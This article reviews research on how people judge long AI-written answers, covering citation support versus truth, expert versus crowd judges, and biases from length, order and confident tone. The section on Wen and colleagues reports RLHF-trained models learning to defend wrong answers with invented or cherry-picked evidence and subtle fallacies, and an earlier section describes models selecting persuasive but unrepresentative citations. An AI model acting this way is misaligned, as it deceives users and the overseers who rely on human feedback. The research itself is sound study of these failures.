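Judges don't have to look beyond the references, so they can accept a false claim if its source is wrong. In the WebGPT paper, one demonstrator's answer about offensive words states that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would put its origin in the Stone Age. The dictionary website cited there has the same error, so a judge could reasonably mark the claim as supported.

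Menick and colleagues measured the difference between support and truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Judges who saw GopherCite's answers with their quotations rated 59.3% of them plausible and supported. Other judges saw the same answers without the quotations, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, and rated only 22.2% both truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers were therefore judged plausible and supported but not both truthful and informative.

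One question was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and judges accepted this as supported. The true answer is hard to support with a quotation because few people have written that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow. The same problem affects many negative claims and statistics, which may follow from many documents without appearing in any of them.

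TruthfulQA questions are designed to elicit false answers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ELI5 questions. A study could estimate the ELI5 gap by having experts research a sample of the claims that judges marked as supported to determine whether they are true.

### References that persuade

Nakano and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, which is that training on these judgements rewards a model for finding references that judges will believe. A judge who sees only the quotations a model has chosen can't tell what it left out, so an answer that cites one striking study looks well supported even if several later studies failed to replicate it. A more capable model would be better at finding evidence that is convincing but unrepresentative.

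Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment, they worded questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in sceptical, neutral and believing ways, such as "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT tended to give more inaccurate answers to the believing versions, although there were too few questions for a firm conclusion. It also relied on an unreliable source when it answered a TruthfulQA question by saying that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Citations can make such answers more dangerous by making them look more authoritative.

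Restricting models to a list of trusted sites would not solve the problem. Menick and colleagues note that even good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors and bias, and that no list would cover every topic. A model could also still quote selectively from accurate sources.

Both teams suggest debate as a possible remedy. In a debate, one model presents evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it, so the judge sees what the first model left out. This could also help with negative claims, since a judge could accept one if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. Neither team tested this on its system. Debate would make comparisons even slower, and it relies on the opponent finding the missing evidence and the judge understanding it.

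*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a difference in citations changed an answer's chance of winning a comparison, after allowing for its length and content. The paper uses 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions, and 169 from a smaller dataset called ResearchQA. Language models wrote all the answers, with citations, and judges could open the sources.

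Answers with more citations than their rivals won less often, which suggests that judges weren't easily impressed by citations. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's lead in number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, while the same increase in the variety of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance. In ResearchQA, the corresponding figures were 6.5 points lower and 11.7 points higher. Judges there also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

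These results suggest that simply adding more citations doesn't win votes. They don't address cherry-picking, because a count of citations can't show whether the sources are representative. Hou and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations. Judges may dislike something else about answers with many citations, such as a style that is hard to read.

### More recent comparisons with human answers

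OpenScholar, a newer system than WebGPT and GopherCite, searches 45 million research papers and writes answers with citations. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI developed it and compared its answers with expert-written ones in a well-known study published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the university, scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time, and it cited sources as accurately as the experts did.

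Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reported that the judges were experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. The 51% win rate, for a small version of OpenScholar with 8 billion parameters, is practically a draw, and it would take about 9,600 independent judgements to show that the lead was not due to chance. A draw is still impressive because the competing answers came from people who knew the field, rather than from Reddit users and contractors as in the earlier studies. A version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o won 70% of its comparisons with the experts, while GPT-4o alone won only 32%.

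OpenScholar had an advantage in length. The experts' answers averaged 424 words and OpenScholar's at least 700. A longer answer can cover more research, which is a benefit in a literature review, but judges may also favour length for its own sake. The difference would also have made it easier to guess which answer a person had written.

The systems in this study used GPT-4-era models, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these win rates probably underestimate how well current models would do against the same experts.

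Most of the newer studies can't settle this because they compare models only with each other. Many concern "deep research" systems, which read many sources and write a long report. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) collected overall preferences for 600 comparisons, three for each of 200 questions. Two smaller rounds followed with more knowledgeable judges, including one in which experts judged reports on questions they had written. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 judges with at least a master's degree. At least three judges compared each pair of reports, and the majority decided.

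Human answers are hard to include in such studies because they can take a long time to write. A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes, but an expert might need days to write a research report with full citations. Researchers could reduce the work by collecting human reports on a small set of questions and reusing them for each new model. They would have to keep the reports private, because a model that found one online could copy it.

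## Domain experts as judges

Someone who knows the subject of a question can often spot errors and omissions that a model's own quotations would not reveal. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song, Iyyer and Choi hired domain experts to compare long answers. The experts seem to have paid more attention to facts than WebGPT's judges did, but they often disagreed with one another about which answer was better.

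### The 2023 study

Xu and colleagues recruited experts through Upwork, a freelancing website. They gave 35 candidates a paid trial, and 13 met the requirements and wanted to continue. Each of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and had done work in that field, such as teaching. For each question, an expert chose the better of two answers, said whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph explaining it. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25.

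The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers. Of these, 75 paired a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one from a 2022 version of GPT-3, and the other 65 paired a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one that had fewer votes. The questions dated from July to December 2021, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the Reddit answers.

| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3 to the Reddit answer | Preferred the Reddit answer with more votes | Fleiss' kappa |
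| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Average | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

The average of 61.8% gives every field equal weight, but history had the most judgements and was the model's worst field. The percentages imply that experts chose GPT-3 in 78 of 145 judgements across all fields, or 54%, so it is unclear whether these experts preferred the model overall.

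The figures for single fields are even less certain. Each field had only ten questions comparing GPT-3 with Reddit, except history, which had 15. The 90% in law is nine choices out of ten by one lawyer. A 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%, but it accounts only for the choice of questions and not for the fact that another lawyer might have had different preferences.

On the history questions, the Reddit answers averaged 356 words and the model's about 85, so the model may have lost because its answers were too short. Some of the study's questions came from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum whose answers may be better than those on "Explain Like I'm Five".

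In the comparisons between two Reddit answers, which were meant as a check on the judges, experts chose the answer with more votes only 62.4% of the time. Experts would therefore often have disagreed with ELI5's choice of reference.

A later, larger study involving two of the same researchers, *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), asked graduates in the same seven fields to compare GPT-4's answers with top-voted Reddit answers to 698 questions. The graduates preferred GPT-4's answers 80.7% of the time, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history. The history result reversed the earlier one, but the model had changed and so had the human answers, which this time all came from "Explain Like I'm Five". Both models are now long out of date, and the two studies are useful today mainly for what they show about the judges.

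### The reasons experts gave

To find out what the experts cared about, Xu and colleagues read 50 of the experts' written explanations and 50 by WebGPT's judges, all from comparisons between a person's answer and a model's. They noted which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations, and WebGPT's judges mentioned it in 20. One expert, for example, rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners dissolve them. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for WebGPT's judges. WebGPT's judges cared more than experts did about conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to assess without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding decided the choice most often for both groups.

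The difference in accuracy is too large to be a fluke of sampling (p is about 0.003), but the one in completeness could easily be chance (p is about 0.2). There are also several possible explanations for the first difference besides expertise:

- The groups judged different questions and different models. GPT-3 answered from memory, while WebGPT had web pages to draw on, so the experts may simply have had more errors to find.
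- Xu and colleagues asked the experts to comment on false statements and on whether the answers covered every part of the question. WebGPT's judges could write what they liked, or nothing.
- The experts' explanations averaged about 174 words, compared with 46 for WebGPT's judges, which leaves more room to mention everything.

Doctors who weren't prompted in this way mentioned accuracy less. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had put their own medical questions to pairs of models. Only 153 came with a reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. (The paper's abstract also ranks clarity of presentation above accuracy, but this contradicts its results.) These shares aren't directly comparable with the 36 out of 50, because each reason was assigned to a single category. Still, they suggest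 that experts don't always put accuracy first when nobody asks them about it.

A judge's effort may matter as much as their knowledge. Half of the MedArena judgements took less than 55 seconds, which is hardly enough time for even a specialist to check a long answer. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study had to write a paragraph, which probably made them read more carefully.

Completeness can also be an unreliable guide to an answer's quality. When asked why people go bald on top of the head, GPT-3 gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one, while the Reddit answer gave a single theory. The expert chose GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that both answers omitted genetics, which the expert considered the main cause.

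### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

Giving both kinds of judge the same pairs is a better way to test whether expertise changes the result. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, did this with 71 questions about cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Five cardiologists wrote answers, and so did a version of GPT-4 with access to the Japanese treatment guidelines. Ten doctors from other specialties and three other cardiologists then judged every pair without knowing which answer came from the model, and they could not call a tie.

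The non-specialists preferred the model 81.1% of the time and the cardiologists 83.6%. The cardiologists also rated the model's answers higher for accuracy, so their preference wasn't based only on style. On these questions, a study with only non-specialist judges would have reached the same conclusion. But the non-specialists were doctors, who know far more about heart disease than a typical crowdworker.

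In an earlier study, judges preferred the human answers, again regardless of their level of expertise. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about medicines that staff had sent to a German hospital's advice service, and compared the service's replies with those of GPT-3.5. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, judged the answers. All three preferred the service's replies and found factual errors more often in the model's. With only one doctor at each level, the study can't separate the effect of experience from personal differences. The three doctors also co-wrote the paper.

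Expertise should matter more when two answers are close, or when the worse one contains a plausible error that only a specialist would notice. Neither study rules this out, because one side won easily in both.

### What disagreement means

The experts in the 2023 study agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for WebGPT's contractors. The difference is hard to interpret because some of the expert pairs were easier and WebGPT's figure includes ties. Sachdeva and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, to measure agreement on about 15% of their questions. Alpha ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, but these values are very rough because there were only about 15 questions per field.

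Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement doesn't mean that one of the experts is mistaken. In their example, two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One physicist rejected an answer that used an analogy with ocean waves, because water waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other preferred that answer because the analogy was easy to picture. Each could accept all of the other's points about the answers and still choose differently. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single score for overall quality is not meaningful.

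The alternative view is that individual verdicts are noisy and researchers should average more of them. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated answers from several systems. The reliability of a single rating, which is roughly the share of its variation that reflects real differences between answers, was only 0.109. Averaging improves this in a predictable way. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

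reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five clinicians this gives 0.38, which matches the figure in the paper. Reaching 0.8 would take about 33 clinicians. The five still showed a clear overall pattern, ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57% of the time.

Averaging over many judges gives a stable estimate of what a typical judge prefers, but it doesn't help if there is no typical judge. Suppose half of all physicists want technical precision and half want a vivid picture. With enough physicists judging, the win rate for the wave analogy settles at 50%, which looks like indifference even though every physicist has a firm preference.

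In the amyloidosis study, the non-specialist judges disagreed more than chance would explain. If all ten had the same 81% chance of choosing the model's answer, the model's win rate with each of them over 71 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and nearly all the rates would fall between 72% and 90%. The actual rates ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%. The doctor who chose the model's answer 31% of the time was probably not just careless, because random choices would rarely stray that far from 50% (p is about 0.002). Unless this doctor misunderstood the task, some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences in what judges want.

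Some of the disagreement between experts is surely noise. Researchers could measure how much by showing judges the same pair again a few weeks later. A judge who reverses the verdict probably had no stable preference. Experts may also disagree about a fact, in which case some of them are wrong, and a majority vote could overrule the only person who knows the answer.

### Matching the expert to the question

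A computer scientist isn't an expert on every topic in computer science. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues varied how closely their judges' knowledge matched the questions. Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, ranked research reports in groups of three, with ties allowed, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs. In the first round, the researchers assigned questions at random. In the second, the four computer scientists picked questions in or near their own areas. In the third, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the answers.

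In the first round, two experts judged each set of reports and agreed on 55.0% of pairs, if a tie called by only one of them counts as a disagreement. According to the paper, giving half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right. Even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, bringing agreement to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if these cases received full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

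Agreement also varied with the systems being compared, from 73.1% for two systems of very different quality to 55.3% for the two best. Low agreement can therefore mean that the systems were close in quality rather than that the judges were poor. In *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical models that process audio, six doctors agreed 59.6% of the time, also with ties as a separate verdict. That figure is based on only 18 shared comparisons and has a 95% interval of 46.0% to 73.8%.

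One might expect experts to agree more when they know the topic better. The study can't test this, because only one expert judged each question in the second and third rounds. Instead, the researchers compared the experts with an automatic judge, a language model that scored the reports on relevance, coverage and citations:

| Round | Pairs | Agreement between expert and automatic judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
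| Random questions | 600 | 51.6% |
| Questions near the expert's area | 60 | 65.0% |
| Expert's own questions | 75 | 57.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the automatic judge is more like someone with general knowledge of the field than a specialist. The evidence is weak. The last two rows represent 39 matches out of 60 and 43 out of 75, a difference that chance could easily produce (p is about 0.4). The two rounds also used different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the systems between rounds.

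In a follow-up, the researchers showed experts 151 cases, often with the model's reasoning, in which the experts and the automatic judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. In both rounds, experts insisted on their own verdict 15–17% of the time. But they were more likely to switch to the model's verdict when the topic was only near their area, and more likely to call the difference subjective when they had written the question themselves. So people who know a topic well don't necessarily think there is one right answer about whether a passage is relevant.

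The experts also seemed to have different priorities. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed their ratings of relevance and whether citations supported the claims. This fits Xu and colleagues' view of disagreement, but each expert rated reports on at most ten questions, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

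### Judging criteria separately

If experts disagree because they weigh qualities differently, researchers can ask about each quality separately, as Xu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both recommend. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts' overall preferences were a poor test of the automatic judge's coverage scores. In the second round, those scores matched overall preferences in only 25.0% of pairs, but matched experts' separate ratings of coverage in 58.3%.

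The human evaluation in *ASQA*, which combined separate criteria with an overall verdict, shows what can go wrong. The researchers judged the answers themselves, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the systems scored as follows, as a percentage of the available points:

| System | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall impression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passage copied from Wikipedia | 44.4% | 42.2% | 37.8% |
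| A language model that had read one such passage | 36.7% | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| The same model without a passage | 35.6% | 32.2% | 21.1% |

The copied passage beat the second system on both criteria but finished behind it overall. The researchers suggest length as the reason. The passages averaged 197 words and the second system's answers averaged 63, and neither criterion rewarded brevity. The overall gap is only 1.5 points out of 45, so this reversal might not happen again.

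The model without a passage is a stronger example. It did almost as well on comprehensiveness as the version with a passage, but its overall score was about half as high. A separate check found that its answers correctly covered 8.4% of the possible readings of a question, compared with 25.7% for the other version. The judges probably noticed that its answers were wrong, and only the overall question, of the three, let them report this. Separate criteria work only if they cover everything that matters, and an overall question helps to show when something is missing.

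More criteria also mean more statistical tests. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, heart subspecialists compared general cardiologists' assessments of 107 cases with and without help from AMIE, a medical language model. They judged aspects such as diagnosis and management separately. For the response as a whole, they preferred the assisted version in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The paper reports p = 0.02, but without ties the result is 50 wins to 35, and a two-tailed binomial test, as used in the ELI5 paper, gives about 0.13. For management, the paper reports p = 0.008, and the same test gives about 0.08. Neither result is significant by this test, though AMIE's help may well have been useful.

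Experts can mark errors instead of giving scores or votes, so that another person can check their judgements. Sachdeva and colleagues had experts highlight each faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it, using five categories: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevance, incompleteness, and unhelpful references or examples. One expert highlighted a Reddit answer's claim that uranium is a fairly rare element and cited the World Nuclear Association against it.

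The experts marked about 1,800 errors. Most of what people and GPT-4 wrote was accurate and relevant, but both often left out important information. GPT-4 also invented web links. In the paper's results, GPT-4 scored better overall in every field, but the overall score includes the experts' preference for one answer as well as the errors they found, so it isn't independent evidence that their preference was right.

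The largest test of whether experts' preferences match their own separate ratings comes from medicine. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians. In about 5,200 of these comparisons, the same clinician had also rated both answers for harmlessness and accuracy:

| | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
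| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, partly because the preferred answer was often no safer than the other. But in most of those cases the clinician had rated the two answers equally safe, and so had no safety reason to choose either. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. They may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, so the true link between preference and safety or accuracy could be weaker.

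The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three "surface" features, but that label is questionable for completeness, because an answer that omits a warning sign can harm a patient.

The case against relying on preferences is stronger for absolute safety. The model that clinicians liked best received a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. The two models did not face the same cases, so this doesn't prove that the favourite was more dangerous. But an 18% failure rate would be alarming for any medical system, and win rates can't reveal it because they only compare models with each other.

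## Experiments on what sways a judge

Judges may not know why they preferred an answer. Someone who praises an answer for its accuracy may have trusted it because it sounded confident. Researchers can test what sways judges by changing one feature of an answer, or how they present it, and seeing whether the verdicts change. They have done this with length, order and tone, and have also compared different kinds of judges and questions.

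### Length

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* compares human choices with a simple rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matched some groups of judges much better than others:

| Judges | Answers compared | Pairs | Judges chose the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | Two Reddit answers, or Reddit and GPT-3 | 129 | 68% |
| WebGPT's contractors | Person and model | 637 | 52% |
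| WebGPT's contractors | Two models | 1,923 | 57% |
| 2021 volunteers | Person and model | 419 | 61% |
| 2021 volunteers | Two models | 370 | 48% |

The experts' figure is clearly above 50% (95% confidence interval 60–76%), but this doesn't prove they were biased. Experts gave completeness as one of the reasons for their choices, and a judge who cared only about completeness would often pick the longer answer.

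Among the 2021 volunteers, the 61% could come from a preference for human answers. They preferred the human answer in 81% of pairs, and the researchers had deliberately used the longest one available. Suppose length had no influence, and the human answer was longer in a share x of the pairs. The longer answer would then win

0.81x + 0.19(1 − x)

of the time, which equals 61% if x is 68%. The volunteers also compared some answers on coherence and factual correctness. Human answers won 87% and 95% of those comparisons, and longer answers won 62% and 68%. The same calculation gives an x of 66% for coherence and 70% for correctness. If human answers were longer in about two thirds of the pairs, all three results make sense without any length bias.

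Length can also count against an answer. When WebGPT's judges compared a person's answer with a model's, they found the shorter one more coherent 62% of the time.

A controlled test would need a short answer, a padded version with the same content in more words, and a fuller version that uses the extra words for relevant facts. Judges would show length bias if they preferred the padded version to the short one, and would show that they valued the added facts if they preferred the fuller version to the padded one.

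Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came fairly close to this design. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, with lengths of about 50 or 100 words and various planted mistakes. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for paid online tasks, 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees judged 200 of the same comparisons. (The paper calls them experts, but the questions didn't require specialist knowledge.) These are the Elo ratings of some of the versions:

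| Version | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Yet the crowdworkers' ratings imply that a long answer with such errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, while the graduates' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time.

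The graduates still preferred longer answers. On average, they rated the long version of an answer 154 points above the short one, compared with 93 points for the crowdworkers. These gaps correspond to win rates of 71% and 63%. The paper describes the graduates as the judges least biased towards length, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings. But some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the graduates' comparisons, so those versions' ratings are rough.

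This experiment doesn't separate length from content either, because a 50-word answer has less room for detail, and detail was one of the criteria. It also can't show how people react to very long answers, since even the long versions were shorter than the average ELI5 answer. Padding may eventually become a disadvantage. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers scored longer texts higher only up to the length at which repetition became a problem.

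The simplest way to keep length from swaying judges is to make both answers the same length. The 2019 follow-up study on knowledge graphs standardised answers at 150 words. This may cut useful material, and it doesn't make judges notice errors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the crowdworkers' ratings imply that, when both answers had 100 words, they would prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only 59% of the time.

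Another option is to leave the answers alone and adjust for length afterwards, with a model such as

log-odds that a judge chooses A = β + γ × (length of A − length of B)

where β is the preference for A when both answers are equally long. Some public leaderboards make a similar adjustment for style. The danger is that if longer answers win because they are more complete, the adjustment takes away credit they deserve.

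### Order and outside hints

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether people favour an answer because of its position. Half of the questions in their pool came from ELI5. They had 75 Mechanical Turk workers each judge 15 pairs of model answers in both orders, without allowing ties. They counted a choice as biased if the worker picked the same position both times, since that meant picking a different answer.

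Workers chose the first position both times, or the second position both times, in 20% of pairs, whichever was more common. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick the first position twice in 25% of pairs and the second position twice in another 25%. The human figure is lower, but that doesn't show that people were unbiased. A coin-tosser is inconsistent without favouring either position. To measure bias, one needs the difference between the two figures. If F is the share of pairs in which workers chose the first position twice, and L is the same for the second position, the first position receives

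50% + (F − L)/2

of all votes. Since 20% is the larger of F and L, the favoured position received between 50% and 60% of the votes. The effect of order could have been zero, or it could have been larger than the 57% preference in the 2019 study.

The workers also judged both orders in the same session, so some may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier verdict, which would hide a bias. Wu and Aji's results don't settle whether order sways judges. They write in their introduction that crowdworkers were almost unbiased by order, but in their analysis they report that crowdworkers had a notable preference for the first answer. The graduates leaned towards the second.

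Researchers can deal with this effect without knowing its size by randomizing the order of the answers. Suppose judges pick the first answer in 20% of comparisons, whatever it says, and prefer system A in 60% of the rest. If A always comes first, its win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. If it always comes second, its win rate is 48%, and it appears to be the worse system. With a random order, A gets half of the votes that go automatically to the first answer, so it wins 58% of the time. This is slightly closer to 50% than the judges' actual preference of 60%, but it still shows that A is the better system.

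Randomising the order of the answers corrects the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts. This matters if researchers want to train a reward model on the verdicts, or to know which answer was better on a particular question. In those cases, they can collect votes in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Showing each order to different people is better, because nobody will remember the pair, but collecting both orders needs twice as many votes either way.

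Koo and colleagues also tested hints unrelated to the answers. They told one group of 75 workers that a large majority, such as 85% of people, preferred one of the two systems. Another group read an irrelevant sentence about one of the systems, for example that it liked to eat oranges and apples. Each pair appeared twice, with the hint attached to a different answer each time. Workers followed the supposed majority both times in 47% of pairs, and chose the system in the irrelevant sentence both times in 35%. Random choices would give 25%. Some workers may have taken the irrelevant sentence as a clue to what the researchers wanted.

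Most studies can keep other people's opinions from swaying judges by hiding any sign of them, such as an ELI5 answer's vote count on Reddit. Well-known model names may have a similar effect, so it is a good idea to label the answers only "A" and "B".

### Confidence and style

A confident tone is harder to remove because it is part of the answer. To study its effect, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions in five styles. Crowdworkers saw two texts at a time and marked the errors in each. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves.

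| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the 95% confidence interval for their error rate in assertive texts is roughly 15–37%. But even 15% is about seven times the rate crowdworkers reported.

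The researchers were not fully neutral judges, because they could tell a text's tone from reading it and expected tone to matter. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers missed so many more errors in the assertive texts.

Telling the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google was not enough to prevent this. They earned £0.60 for each pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read two texts and check both for several kinds of error.

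In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this weakness when trained on human feedback, which rewards them for answers people are likely to approve. Before and after this training, each model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

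The researchers trained a model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. Judges then approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after this training, judges accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. With a reward model made for this task, the acceptance rate for such wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and judges' overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

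The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle fallacies. Judges earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one, so lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

The time limit probably made judges easier to mislead, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Every judge had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how much extra time would help. People who judge ELI5 answers with only two minutes and no sources are in a similar position.

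Wen and colleagues had people judge answers one at a time, but the same problem could affect win rates in pairwise comparisons. If judges chose only by which answer seemed correct, a rise of 9.4 points in approval would give the trained model a win rate of about 54.7% against its earlier version, even though its accuracy barely improved. The experiment used small models from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

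One possible remedy is to have judges check for specific errors before they give an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected errors more strongly when judges did this. Human-written references ranked third of five sources among judges who gave only an overall score, but last among those who also marked errors. Judges marked more factual errors in the references than in any other source, though the differences in scores were small. The stronger link between errors and scores may be partly due to people trying to be consistent, since the same person gave both the score and the error marks.

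Another option is to ask judges about accuracy and style separately, but they don't always keep the two apart. In one check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers text a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but their bad overall impression also led them to report more factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

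Wu and Aji repeated their experiment with separate questions on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowdworkers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. This 8-point gap was smaller than the 33-point gap on a single overall question, so the separate question didn't help them notice errors. The graduates rated the correct answers 253 points higher on accuracy, compared with 197 points higher on the overall question. Separate questions may therefore help only judges who can already recognise errors.

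### Crowdworkers who skim or use chatbots

Some judges hardly read the text they rate. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had three crowdworkers rate each of 200 stories of up to 150 words on a five-point scale for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

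Mechanical Turk overstated how long some workers spent on each task, because they accepted several tasks at once and the platform timed them all simultaneously. It recorded an average of 360 seconds per task for one worker, but the times between submissions showed that the real average was 22 seconds.

Results also varied from day to day. With the same stories and the same requirements for workers, the average relevance rating was 3.71 on two days and 3.46 on another. Agreement on grammar, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 on the first day and −0.03 on the second.

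Judges who vote at random pull the win rate towards 50%. If 42% of votes are random, a true preference of 65% appears as 58.7%, and a study needs about three times as many votes to detect it. In practice, a judge who skims may instead favour whichever answer looks longer or more fluent, and a larger sample won't correct that bias.

A high approval rate on past tasks is a poor filter for workers, though researchers often require one. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, because few employers reject bad work. Even when they required a 99% approval rate and 10,000 completed tasks, about 35% of ratings still came from workers who were too fast.

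Filtering by actual working time looks more promising. On the worst day, removing fast workers raised the average coherence rating of human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the 4.38 that English teachers gave. But this does not show that the remaining workers were better at recognising bad stories.

Attention checks catch workers who don't read the texts at all, but not those who read them without checking the facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered the wrong prompt, and workers gave these texts the lower rating more than 97% of the time. Crowdworkers on the same project still missed most of the factual errors.

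According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that evaluators on Mechanical Turk were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content. Training may help. The 2021 study recommends showing evaluators examples first, so that they know how carefully they need to read.

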